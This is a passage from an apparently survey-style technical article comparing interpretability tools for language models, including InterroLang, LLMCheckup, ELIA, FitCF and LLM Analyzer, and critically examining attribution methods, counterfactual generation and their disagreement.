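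InterroLang uses Polyjuice to write counterfactuals, but Polyjuice often failed to find an edit that flipped the prediction. It uses another language model, Dolly, to write free-text rationales, working from sample rationales by ChatGPT. Neither Dolly nor ChatGPT made the prediction that the rationale is supposed to explain. Wang and colleagues had good reason to object to this reliance on outside models. They consider having a model explain its own predictions crucial for faithfulness, though this doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

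Using one model for everything also means that a weak model can parse the user's questions poorly. In LLMCheckup, a user who examines Falcon 1B also relies on Falcon to parse the questions, and it gets more than a third of them wrong. InterroLang uses a separate small BERT model trained for parsing, so its accuracy doesn't depend on which model the user examines. That parser got 79% to 84% of the study participants' questions right on InterroLang's three datasets.

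InterroLang sensibly asks for clarification when several operations seem likely or the user hasn't said which example to use. This makes the conversation longer but reduces the risk of answering the wrong question. InterroLang and TalkToModel were also tested on users, unlike Wang and colleagues' system.

### ELIA's heatmaps and document searches

ELIA, from February 2026, uses a language model instead of a template to write its explanations. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* describes it as a web application for people who find the output of interpretability tools hard to read. ELIA analyzes OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, generates an explanation from each chart in English or German.

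The three systems implement the tools differently:

| | InterroLang | LLMCheckup | ELIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained model | BERT-type classifiers | open models, 1 to 70 billion parameters | OLMo 2 7B |
| Attribution | integrated gradients | four methods from Inseq | three methods from Inseq |
| Similar texts | separate sentence encoder | sentence embeddings, encoder not named | search of training documents |
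| Counterfactuals | Polyjuice | the explained model, prompted | none |
| Wording of replies | mostly templates | mostly templates | a helper model |

ELIA's attribution page offers saliency (which uses the gradient directly), integrated gradients and occlusion. It also searches Dolma, the collection of documents OLMo was trained on, for the texts closest to the user's prompt.

A second page has another similarity search that reveals more about the model. It compares the user's prompt with 120 categories of prompts, such as translation into German or naming a country's capital. ELIA represents each category by averaging the vectors that five sample prompts produce at the last token of OLMo's last layer. It computes the same kind of vector for the user's prompt and ranks the categories by cosine similarity. Because the vectors come from OLMo itself, the ranking describes how the model being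 explained represents the prompt, although it returns types of task rather than individual examples.

A third page traces how information flows through the network's layers. ELIA's developers use the prompt "The capital of France is" to show how the pages complement one another. The heatmap highlights "France", the second page places the prompt near "country capitals" and "next item", and the third shows internal features related to countries and geography.

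ELIA can't generate counterfactuals, so a user who sees "France" highlighted can't ask it for the smallest edit that would change the answer. ELIA's developers say a fuller view of the model might need counterfactual editing.

### What goes wrong when a model describes a heatmap

A template only inserts numbers that a program has calculated, whereas a language model can misread a number, exaggerate it or add an unsupported interpretation. Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge that templates make a conversation less natural, so there is a trade-off between readable text and text that is certain to match the results.

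LLMCheckup shows what can happen without a template. It has tutorials for users with different levels of expertise, and the model writes some of them. When asked to explain data augmentation to a beginner, the model began by writing that "nobody in the NLP community seems to understand what it is". It then described rotating and flipping, which apply to images, not text, and beginners are the users least able to spot such a mistake. The answer for experts correctly described how LLMCheckup replaces words with synonyms.

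ELIA reduces this risk in two ways. First, the helper model receives more than a picture of the heatmap. A program also gives it a written summary of the main results, including the input tokens with the most influence and the output tokens they affected most. Second, ELIA checks the finished text in several steps:

1. The helper model lists every factual claim in its own text.
2. A program compares claims about numbers with the data behind the chart.
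3. The helper model judges whether less precise claims, such as "early layers handle syntax", are plausible given the data.
4. The user sees which claims passed, along with the evidence.

The check confirmed 628 of 667 claims across the three pages, or 94%. Descriptions of heatmaps did worse than the rest:

| Attribution method | Claims confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 59 of 68 | 86.8% |
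| Integrated gradients | 56 of 61 | 91.8% |
| Occlusion | 66 of 75 | 88.0% |

In total, 23 of the 204 claims about heatmaps failed, or about 11%. One sample description contains seven claims. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of failing, more than half of such descriptions would contain at least one unconfirmed claim. Errors probably cluster in certain texts, so the true share may be lower, but readers will probably still encounter errors regularly.

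The ELIA paper calls this a test of faithfulness, but it only checks whether the text matches the tool's output, not whether that output is right about the model. If integrated gradients gives a high score to a word that hardly affected the prediction, an accurate description of the heatmap will repeat the mistake and pass the test.

The check can also verify claims that the data doesn't support. In one example, the text includes the claim that the word "of" helped connect "capital" to "France" and ensured that the model answered "Paris". ELIA marks this as verified because the average score for "of" was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. But the score only measures how much weight the method gave the word, so it can't establish that the word connected the other two or that the answer depended on it.

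Another claim is that the brightest tokens were pivotal in shaping the output. The helper model accepted this partly because those tokens contribute to the sentence's grammar and coherence. That makes the claim plausible, but it isn't evidence from the heatmap.

Using the same model as writer and judge adds to the problem, since it may be too ready to accept its own reasoning. To reduce this risk, ELIA uses programmed comparisons where possible, gives the judge strict rules and turns off random sampling. The first two measures help, but turning off random sampling only makes the judge's verdict consistent, whether or not it is right. Using a different model as judge, or having people check a sample of claims, would be a stronger test.

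The check also covers only what the text includes, so a description that leaves out the most important token could still score 100%. To catch omissions, a program could compare the tokens in the text with the highest-scoring tokens in the heatmap.

Some researchers also let language models choose what to investigate. The ELIA paper cites work from 2024 and 2025 on agents that design interpretability experiments from start to finish. In ELIA itself, the user chooses the analysis, and LLMCheckup's model chooses an operation only in response to a request. An agent that chose analyses on its own would need a further check that it chose the right one, because even an accurate summary of the wrong analysis is little use.

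### Did ELIA help its users?

ELIA's developers tested it with 18 undergraduate computer science students, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. Each student used and rated all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Sessions lasted about an hour.

The students gave the attribution page significantly lower ratings than the other two pages. Its heatmap got the lowest median score in the study for ease of use, 3 out of 5, even with a written explanation beside it. The three-dimensional map of task categories got a median of 5 for clarity. In interviews, students said they liked charts they could explore and found heatmaps confusing.

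Novices answered 95% of the questions correctly, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant. ELIA's developers take this as a sign that the written explanations helped novices catch up. This is weak evidence, because with only 18 people a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The questions may also have been easy, since all three groups averaged at least 95%.

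The study also had no group that used the charts without the written explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. Students often relied on the person running the session for context, which may have helped them as much as the explanations did. A better test would give half the students only the charts, and put known errors in some of the explanations given to the other half to see whether they notice.

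## How can one tool's output guide another?

LLMCheckup and ELIA leave users to compare the results of different tools. In a chain, one tool's output becomes another tool's input, and the user sees only the final result. FitCF, a chain later built by some of LLMCheckup's developers, uses word scores and embeddings to help a language model write counterfactuals. Other researchers have reversed the direction, calculating word scores from altered texts or using generated counterfactuals to improve a similarity search.

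### From important words to an edit

A language model editing a news story may change the wrong words. Feature attribution can show it which words mattered to a classifier. *FitCF* lists several earlier systems of this kind. MICE (2021) edits a text so that the classifier gives a chosen alternative label. TIGTEC (2023) finds the words that most influence a prediction, masks them and has another model fill the gaps. CREST (2023) combines a method that selects the passages supporting a prediction with a model that fills in masked passages.

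FIZLE (2024) asks a language model to name the important words in a text and then to edit the text with those words in mind, so it doesn't need an attribution method. FitCF cautions that words named this way may be unfaithful or made up, and it introduces ZeroCF, which uses an attribution method to score each word's contribution to the prediction of a BERT classifier trained on the task. The language model then receives the text, BERT's label and the top-scoring words, and has to change the label with as few edits as possible.

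FitCF adds worked examples to the prompt, which it produces without human help:

1. A sentence encoder turns every text in the dataset into an embedding.
2. A clustering program sorts the embeddings into groups (five for news stories, four for film reviews) and picks the texts closest to the centre of each group.
3. ZeroCF writes a counterfactual for each of these texts, guided by BERT's important words.
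4. BERT labels the edited texts, and the program discards any that kept their original label. It adds more texts from near the centres until it has ten examples for news or eight for reviews.
5. The language model receives these examples, the new text, the new text's important words and a target label, and writes the final counterfactual.

Here the embeddings provide a varied set of examples for the prompt. Unlike in similarity search, the user isn't meant to read those examples as precedents for the prediction.

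In step 4, BERT checks only the worked examples. FitCF returns the final edit whether or not it flips a prediction, so a user still has to test it.

### What the worked examples add

The FitCF paper tests the three systems on AG News, a set of news stories in four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology), and on the film reviews in SST2. It compares four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. The ranges below show the lowest and highest flip rates among those methods on AG News.

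| System | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 93.5% | 49.0% | 21.5% |
| ZeroCF | 93.5–98.0% | 51.0–68.0% | 16.7–25.0% |
| FitCF | 94.0–96.0% | 56.0–62.0% | 39.0–77.0% |

The gain is clearest on the largest model. There was little left to improve with Llama or on the film reviews. On the reviews, FIZLE already flipped 87% to 96% of predictions, and FitCF flipped 89% to 100%.

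FitCF had a higher flip rate than FIZLE in all 24 combinations of dataset, language model and attribution method. Its flip rate was higher than ZeroCF's in only 17 of the combinations and lower in six, although *FitCF* claims that the method consistently outperforms ZeroCF.

Comparing FIZLE with ZeroCF shows how much it helps to take the important words from BERT instead of from the language model itself. With the largest model on AG News, ZeroCF did slightly better than FIZLE with three attribution methods and worse with the fourth, so BERT's words were not much more useful there than the language model's own. Most of FitCF's gain must come from something else, probably the worked examples. The target label may also have helped, because FitCF's prompt specifies the category to aim for, while ZeroCF's only requires a different one. No experiment separates the effects of these two changes.

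The 77% flip rate from the plain gradient is less impressive because the edits were so large. *FitCF* measures edit size as the number of word changes divided by the number of words in the original. The plain gradient averaged 0.99, so the edits changed about as many words as the stories contained. The other three attribution methods averaged 0.33 to 0.35, with flip rates of 39% to 45%. ZeroCF's highest flip rate on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, 68%, also came from the plain gradient, with an average edit size of 2.10. A few very long outputs may have raised these averages, but edits this large are closer to new stories than to counterfactuals.

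### Removing one part at a time

FitCF's developers also ran the system with parts missing, using Qwen 72B. These are the flip rates on AG News:

| Attribution method | Full system | No important words | Half the examples | No check by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 77.0% | 41.5% | 13.5% | 34.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 42.0% | 37.5% | 15.5% | 40.5% |
| LIME | 45.0% | 40.7% | 18.0% | 42.5% |
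| SHAP | 39.0% | 37.0% | 14.0% | 34.0% |

Cutting the number of examples from ten to five hurt FitCF's performance the most. With five, it did worse than ZeroCF, which uses none, for all four attribution methods. It is unclear why five examples would be worse than none when ten are so much better. The result may depend heavily on which examples end up in the prompt, but testing only five and ten examples isn't enough to tell.

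For every attribution method except the plain gradient, removing the important words lowered the flip rate by only 2 to 4.5 points, which may be due to chance. Without those words, the choice of method should hardly matter, so the four runs were probably nearly identical. Their flip rates still ranged from 37.0% to 41.5%, a spread of 4.5 points, which is as large as the largest of those drops.

On the film reviews, no removal caused a drop of more than 7 points. Most of the evidence that word scores improve the edits therefore comes from one attribution method on one dataset, the same combination that produced the near-total rewrites.

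### Whose prediction does FitCF explain?

FitCF uses two classifiers, BERT and a language model. BERT supplies the important words and the original label, and it checks the examples. The language model writes the edit and then judges whether the label has changed. A high flip rate shows that BERT's important words can be useful in a prompt, but it doesn't show that the language model relied on the same words.

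FitCF assumes that its conclusions hold for either classifier because BERT and the language models perform about equally well. This is reasonable for the film reviews, where BERT was right 92% of the time and the language models 90% to 95%. On AG News, however, BERT's accuracy was 93%, compared with 72% for Llama and 79% for Qwen 72B. Because their accuracies differ by 14 points, BERT and Qwen must disagree on at least 14% of the news stories. For those stories, the prompt gives Qwen a starting label that it would not have predicted.

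The flip test is also unusual because the language model sees the original and the edit together and answers yes or no to whether their labels differ, rather than labelling the edited text in a fresh context. A model that always answered yes would have a flip rate of 100%. The developers don't report testing pairs of texts with the same label, which would have measured this tendency. Llama's high scores may therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer yes. This could also help explain why the smallest model did best here, whereas larger models had higher flip rates in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues.

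FitCF offers another explanation, that a stronger model uses context better, so a misleading edit is less likely to change its prediction. In one example, an edit replaces "Wall St.'s Nest Egg" with "The Olympics" in the headline of a story about the housing sector. The story is still about business, so a good classifier should keep the business label.

That edit is one of five worked examples that FitCF selected for a prompt. Another changes the name of a tennis tournament to "International Event", and a third changes "Kayak" to "Kayaking Competition". Most readers would still call both stories sports news. If these examples passed BERT's check, then BERT changes its label over trivial details, and FitCF shows another model these edits as examples of how to write a counterfactual. This is the main danger of chaining tools, because a user who sees only the final edit can't tell that it began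 with a quirk of BERT.

The obvious remedy is to use the model being explained both to calculate the word scores and to check the examples. *FitCF* notes that Inseq can produce such scores for generative models, but its experiments use only BERT. iFlip comes closer to this remedy because it uses the explained model's confidence to guide each revision.

### A perfect correlation among four methods

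If FitCF works because attribution finds the right words, more faithful attribution should lead to better counterfactuals. The FitCF paper tests this by ranking the four attribution methods by faithfulness and by counterfactual quality, then comparing the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On AG News, the ranking by sufficiency, which tests whether the top-scoring words alone support the prediction, was identical to the ranking by counterfactual quality.

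A perfect match is weak evidence when there are only four items to rank. Four methods can be ranked in $4!=24$ ways, so a random order would match 1 time in 24, or about 4%. The developers also compared three measures of faithfulness on two datasets. If those six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one perfect match would be

$$1-\left(\tfrac{23}{24}\right)^6\approx 23\%.$$

LIME and SHAP are also nearly tied at the top of the sufficiency ranking. Their scores match to two decimal places with all three language models, so their order depends on differences too small to appear in the published table.

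*FitCF* concludes that faithful attribution and good counterfactuals are strongly correlated, but flip rates alone don't support this. On AG News, the plain gradient did worst on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, yet it produced the 77% flip rate. *FitCF* sensibly also considers fluency and closeness to the original when judging quality, but four methods are far too few to support its conclusion.

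### Words that the model names itself

A language model's own list of important words has the advantage of coming from the model being explained, but it can be plainly wrong. FitCF reports that when FIZLE was run with Llama 3 8B on AG News, 64.5% of the lists included words that didn't appear in the story. An attribution method can't make this mistake, because it scores only words in the input.

A program could easily delete words from such a list if they don't appear in the text. Words that do appear and look important but had no effect on the prediction are harder to find, because that requires removing or replacing each word and running the model again.

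In Kalyvas and colleagues' rationale-guided condition, the model first lists the words that caused its label, then edits the text by changing only a minimal set of them. For the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", it lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage". Its edit, "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience", changes three words, compared with seven in the baseline condition.

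This condition produced the edits closest to the original in 15 of 20 settings. In 15 of 20 settings, it also had the highest share of changes inside the passages that human annotators marked as evidence.

Its effect on the flip rate is less clear than Kalyvas and colleagues suggest when they write that rationale guidance lowers faithfulness. It flipped fewer predictions than the chat-history condition in 13 of 20 settings, but it beat the baseline in 11 of 20 and was about one point higher on average. The results depend on the model:

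| Model | Task | Baseline | Rationale-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B | reviews | 80% | 94% |
| Qwen 7B | reviews | 65% | 81% |
| Qwen 32B | reviews | 92% | 82% |
| Qwen 72B | reviews | 94% | 83% |
| Qwen 72B | e-SNLI | 94% | 92% |

On both tasks, the three largest Qwen models flipped fewer predictions with guidance than without it, probably because the instruction prevents the model from changing anything outside its list. If the list leaves out a word that matters, the allowed edits may be too small to flip the prediction. The list may help smaller models more than the restriction hurts them.

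Kalyvas and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that this kind of guidance can make an explanation look better than it is. Annotators would probably also mark "dull" and "predictable", so edits to those words score well for agreement with annotators even when they don't change the model's prediction.

### Word scores from altered texts

Altered texts can also be used to calculate word scores. In the invented film review, the Shapley values came from running the model on every combination of "not" and "good". One of those texts, "a good film", is also a counterfactual, so the same four runs produce both kinds of explanation. Most attribution software shows only the scores, not the runs used to calculate them.

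*Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Analyzer, a system that shows both. The paper calls any altered text a "counterfactual", whether or not it changes the model's answer, but users can filter for the ones that do.

LLM Analyzer first analyses the grammar of the input to decide which parts can be removed together. In "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck", it treats "in the neck" as one segment, because removing only "in" or only "neck" would leave the sentence ungrammatical. If it removes "pain", it also removes "intense" and "in the neck". Users can merge segments or enter replacements, such as "in the stomach", and a language model suggests more. In CafGa, a later tool by Boyle and colleagues, users define the segments themselves.

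This approach avoids most of the damaged text that makes deletion tests hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues ran it on 5,000 sentences from medicine, law, finance, education and news. It produced about 46 altered versions per sentence, and a grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2% of them. But grammatical text can still be odd or misleading. For example, an edit that produces "The patient reports pain" is grammatical but changes the facts about the patient.

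The user then specifies what counts as the same answer, for example that the reply contains the name of a certain drug. The system runs the model being explained five times on each altered text and records how often the reply meets this condition. Kernel SHAP turns these proportions into a score for each segment. With 46 altered versions, a single sentence takes about 230 runs.

Unlike FitCF's scores, these describe the explained model itself, and a user who doubts a score can look at the texts used to compute it. But the scores and the examples come from the same runs, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The grammar rules also limit which combinations the system tries (it never tests "in the neck" without "pain"), so the scores are averages over fewer texts than ordinary Shapley values.

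Cheng and colleagues use a medical exam question about a pregnant woman with a urinary tract infection to show how altered texts can reveal problems that word scores alone would miss. GPT-3.5 correctly chose the drug nitrofurantoin, and the scores suggested that it used sensible information, including "burning upon urination" and "at 22 weeks gestation". An imagined user, a trainee doctor, then looked at the altered texts that kept both phrases. The model was usually right, but for 20 of these texts it chose nitrofurantoin less than half the time. She then changed 22 weeks to 38, when the drug is no longer suitable, and the model usually, but not always, stopped recommending it.

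### How people used LLM Analyzer

Cheng and colleagues presented the system at the IEEE VIS conference in November 2025, along with a small user study. Eight people aged 23 to 32, all with experience of language models, spent up to 20 minutes using it to explain one GPT-3.5 answer to a question from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. All of them completed the task. Afterwards they rated the system on a five-point scale:

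| Question or quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| What if the text changes? | 4.62 |
| How could the answer be different? | 4.38 |
| Why did the model give this answer? | 3.75 |
| What could change without affecting the answer? | 3.62 |
| Easy to use | 4.12 |
| Confidence in using it | 3.50 |

The two highest ratings are for questions that users can answer by looking at altered texts. Answering "why" relies more on the word scores, which two participants had trouble interpreting. Even so, every participant began with these coloured scores and used them to decide where to look.

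Nearly all the participants then filtered for texts that changed the answer and sorted them by length to find the smallest change. By doing this, one participant discovered that removing two seemingly irrelevant segments made the model answer wrongly. This is a sensible way to combine attribution and counterfactuals, because the user checks a suspicion raised by the scores against the model's actual output.

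The study had eight participants, one question and no comparison group, and it measured opinions, so it doesn't show that LLM Analyzer gave people a more accurate understanding of the model. Six researchers in language processing and explainability also tried the system, but their feedback was opinion too. Two highly praised how it combines explanation techniques, and one of them added that users can't make decisions from the scores alone and that the concrete examples help.

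### Generated texts or retrieved ones?

A counterfactual needs a second text to compare with the original, and that text can come from a language model or a similarity search. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) compared the two sources on restaurant reviews in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, to estimate how much a concept such as food, service, ambiance or noise affects a model's predicted star rating.

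One of their examples is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To measure the effect of service, a language model can rewrite the ending as "and friendly waiter". Alternatively, a search can find an existing review with good service that resembles the original in other respects, such as "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." In either case, the estimated effect on the explained model $f$ is

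$$\widehat{\text{effect}}=f(\tilde{x})-f(x),$$

where $x$ is the original and $\tilde{x}$ is the rewritten or retrieved text. Unlike most counterfactuals in this field, $\tilde{x}$ doesn't have to flip a label. It has to change one concept and leave the others alone.

The dataset also includes edits written by people. Gat and colleagues used these to calculate a reference effect and measured how far each method's estimate was from it, averaging over 24 kinds of change, five explained models and three measures of distance. A lower average is better because it means the estimates were closer to the reference.

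| Source of the second text | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Search in a specially trained embedding space | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Search with an ordinary sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Random review with the required value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

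Generated texts were clearly better. An ordinary sentence encoder did only a little better than picking a random review, and the average of ten random reviews (0.54) was more accurate than the encoder's single closest match (0.59). An encoder fine-tuned to predict star ratings did no better than a random choice when used to pick a single text. It probably places reviews with similar ratings close together, so it is poorly suited to finding a review that differs from the original only in how it describes the service.

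Prompted counterfactuals can also guide the training of an embedding space. Gat and colleagues had ChatGPT write counterfactuals for a set of training reviews. They then trained an encoder to place each review close to its counterfactuals and to real reviews with the right combination of concepts, and far from texts that changed the wrong concept. Searching the trained space doesn't require ChatGPT and is up to 1,000 times faster than generating new text.

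Matching is limited mainly by the collection of texts it searches. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to that collection, the error with one match fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The encoder could find a good counterfactual when the collection contained one, but the ordinary collection rarely did.

Gat and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for counterfactuals. Restaurants with good service may also have good food, so simply comparing reviews of good service with reviews of bad service would count some of the effect of food as an effect of service. They call a method order-faithful if it ranks one change above another only when the first has the larger effect on the model. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, and that any method using only observed data can fail to be order-faithful when a hidden factor affects the texts.

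The proof assumes that the counterfactuals change the intended concept and handle the related ones correctly. Asking for this in a prompt doesn't guarantee it. If ChatGPT also makes the food sound better when it rewrites the part about the waiter, the estimate has the same fault as the simple comparison. The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the theorem, although the results above cover only one type of review.

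### Finding artefacts with two kinds of attribution

Pezeshkpour and colleagues look for artefacts in training data by combining feature attribution with instance attribution, which scores training examples by their effect on a prediction. A heatmap can show that a model relied on a colour word, but tracing where it learned to do so requires the training examples. Those examples may have many words in common, so scoring the words as well narrows the search for the artefact. Rajani and colleagues did something similar by hand when they found that BERT linked colours with contradiction.

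Neither method can reveal a pattern that isn't tied to particular words. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) found that feature attribution could reveal known shortcuts in HotpotQA without detailed manual analysis. But changing the order of the paragraphs also often changed a model's answer, and the attribution methods did not reveal this. The model was probably biased towards certain positions, since the answer tends to be in the first paragraph.

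Any chain that starts with word scores can miss a bias that depends on the order of the text. FitCF directs the language model to important words, so the model is unlikely to try moving a paragraph. A user who suspects an order bias has to test the reordered text directly.

### Newer work starts with the experiment

Two papers from 2026 start with counterfactual experiments. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* makes a change, observes how the model's written reasoning differs, and then uses attribution to find which tokens and internal representations carried the effect. Much of the effect passed through tokens in the question and filler tokens, and less through the meaningful words in the response, so a reader who looked only at those words would have missed this pattern. The study covers one setting and one kind of change, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

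*Would this change your answer?* (2026) introduces CHIVE, a pipeline that explains unexpected behaviour by changing the prompt and observing the effect. In one case, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. In another, a model invented a file name, but after CHIVE changed the prompt, it reported that the file was missing.

The researchers also gave AI agents the output of common interpretability techniques and asked them to predict the results of such experiments. The agents couldn't alter the prompt or the model's internals, because doing so would have let them obtain the answer directly. None of the techniques improved their predictions, across two explained models and three families of agents. This is discouraging for chains that use such techniques to choose an edit, though the output may have contained useful information that the agents failed to use.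 Where running the model takes little compute, trying several edits may be a better use of time than working out in advance which one should succeed.

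## When do attributions and counterfactuals agree?

For the review "not a good film", the Shapley values were −2.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". Their absolute values sum to 3, so "not" has a 0.83 share of the attribution and "good" has 0.17. A counterfactual that deletes "not" therefore agrees well with the heatmap. Replacing "good" with "bad" also flips the prediction, but it edits a word with only a 0.17 share. That edit and the heatmap are both correct, though someone who saw them side by side might think one was wrong.

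Attributions and counterfactuals can disagree because they are based on different texts. The Shapley calculation only removes words, so it never runs the model on "not a bad film". They can also disagree because a word can be important to a prediction in more than one way.

### Necessary or sufficient

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, separate two kinds of importance using actual causality, a formal theory of what caused a particular event. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the prediction. It is sufficient to the extent that keeping it preserves the prediction while everything else varies. In simplified notation,

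$$\text{necessity}=\Pr\bigl[f(x'_j,\,x_{-j})\neq y\bigr],\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\Pr\bigl[f(x_j,\,x'_{-j})=y\bigr],$$

where $y$ is the original label, $x_j$ is the feature, $x_{-j}$ is the rest of the input, and a prime marks the part that varies. Both probabilities depend on which changes count as reasonable, and somebody has to decide that.

In the film review, suppose first that words can only disappear, and then that "bad" may also replace "good":

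| Word | Necessity, deletions only | Necessity, with "bad" | Sufficiency, deletions only | Sufficiency, with "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| good | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Allowing a single replacement raises the necessity of "good" from 0 to 1/2. It also lowers the sufficiency of "not", because "not a bad film" keeps the word and still gets a positive label.

An ideal explanation would name features that are both necessary and sufficient, but often no single feature is both. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes if $0.4x_1+0.1x_2+0.1x_3$ is at least 0.5. When all three features are 1, the total is 0.6. Setting $x_1$ to 0 flips the answer, so $x_1$ is necessary, but it isn't sufficient because it contributes only 0.4. Setting $x_2$ to 0 leaves the total at exactly 0.5, so the answer doesn't change. But $x_2$ would matter if $x_3$ were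 already 0, so the theory still counts it as an actual cause. The same problem arises in text when a review contains two words of praise and either would be enough for a positive label.

Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods test whether a feature is necessary for a prediction, while LIME and Shapley values tend to show whether it is sufficient, because they measure its effect across many combinations of the other features. This distinction is useful but approximate, since most of the Shapley value for "not" (−2 of the −2.5) comes from deleting the word from the full review, which tests necessity.

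Another of their examples shows how far the scores can diverge. The model outputs yes if $0.45x_1+0.1x_2$ is at least 0.5, and both features equal 1. In the last two rows, each feature's score is the share of generated counterfactuals that change it. DiCE is a program that searches for a varied set of counterfactuals, and WachterCF follows the 2017 paper on the "closest possible world".

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
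|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, compared with the median input | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, compared with the training data | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| WachterCF | 1.0 | 0.975 |

SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of zero because its baseline is the median of $x_2$, about 0.5. At that value the total just reaches the threshold, so the answer stays the same, but at 0.49 the answer would flip. The counterfactual scores, by contrast, count how often a feature changes but ignore by how much. Lowering $x_1$ by only 0.12 is enough to flip the answer, while $x_2$ has to fall by 0.51, yet the two features get almost the same score.

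### Making the two agree

Attribution compares the input with a baseline. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) combines the two kinds of explanation by using counterfactuals as the baseline. If the baseline is "a good film", only "not" differs from the original review, so "not" gets the whole change of −4. If the baseline is "not a bad film", "good" gets the whole change of −3.

The match becomes exact if we explain the label instead of the score, counting negative as 1 and positive as 0. Each word then gets an attribution of 1 from one baseline and 0 from the other, which averages to 0.5, and each word changes in half of the counterfactuals. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the counterfactuals, Shapley-based attribution is equivalent to how often a feature changes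 in the counterfactuals, whatever method produced them.

This kind of attribution suits a person who wants to overturn a decision. On three public datasets, *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* found that even simple counterfactuals from nearest neighbours gave better results than existing attribution methods. But any gap in the set of counterfactuals carries over to the scores. If the set contained only "a good film", the word "good" would score zero. The two explanations also agree by design, so their agreement can't be used to check either one.

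### Do the top features pass either test?

Mothilal and colleagues measured necessity and sufficiency on three datasets about income and credit, with 200 inputs from each. To test necessity, they let the counterfactual programs change only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, the programs produced the requested counterfactuals at most half the time, and often less than 30% of the time, whichever top feature they changed. When the programs could change every feature except the top three, they almost always succeeded.

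Mothilal and colleagues tested sufficiency by holding a top-ranked feature fixed and letting the others vary. On German-Credit and the income dataset, the counterfactual generators still flipped nearly every prediction, so sufficiency was close to zero. The researchers conclude that the top features are often neither necessary nor sufficient.

That conclusion counts less against attribution than it seems to. Changing one feature was compared with changing 17 others together, and holding one feature out of 20 fixed leaves many ways to flip a prediction. The researchers also asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per input, but changing only a feature with two possible values can produce at most one. Within the top three, higher-ranked features were usually more necessary, so the rankings contained information about what would flip the prediction.

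However, the rankings often differed. For 98% of the German-Credit inputs, DiCE's two most important features were ones that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average. This is partly because DiCE is designed to find varied counterfactuals, which leads it to features that a search for the single closest counterfactual might ignore. Rankings from WachterCF, which isn't designed for variety, were closer to those from LIME and SHAP.

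In a case study, a neural network used 222 features to predict whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. LIME put the most weight on the patients' complaints, SHAP on demographic features and DiCE on triage measurements. LIME's and SHAP's scores were almost uncorrelated. An auditor who saw only LIME's scores might conclude that the model made little use of race or gender, while one who saw SHAP's would investigate.

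### The disagreement problem

LIME and SHAP are both attribution methods, so when they conflict, the cause can't be a difference between attribution and counterfactuals. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about such conflicts. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and almost none of them cared whether the attribution values matched.

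Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if both methods put it in the same position, and sign agreement counts it only if both give it the same sign. Whether two heatmaps agree can therefore depend on the metric. For the film review with $k=2$, occlusion and Shapley have feature and rank agreements of 1, but a sign agreement of 0.5, because they give "good" different signs.

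Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods for an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on news stories from AG News. They looked at the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. The plain gradient and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 0.61, compared with 0.25 for two random rankings of 44 words. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so a user shouldn't read much into which word came third and which came fourth. The lists may still be related, because two random rankings would have a rank agreement of only about 0.02.

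The disagreement is unlikely to be mainly due to too few samples, because the researchers used enough that adding more hardly changed the scores. Disagreement was worse on the news stories than on tables with few features, which suggests that longer prompts could make it even worse, but the study did not test a large language model.

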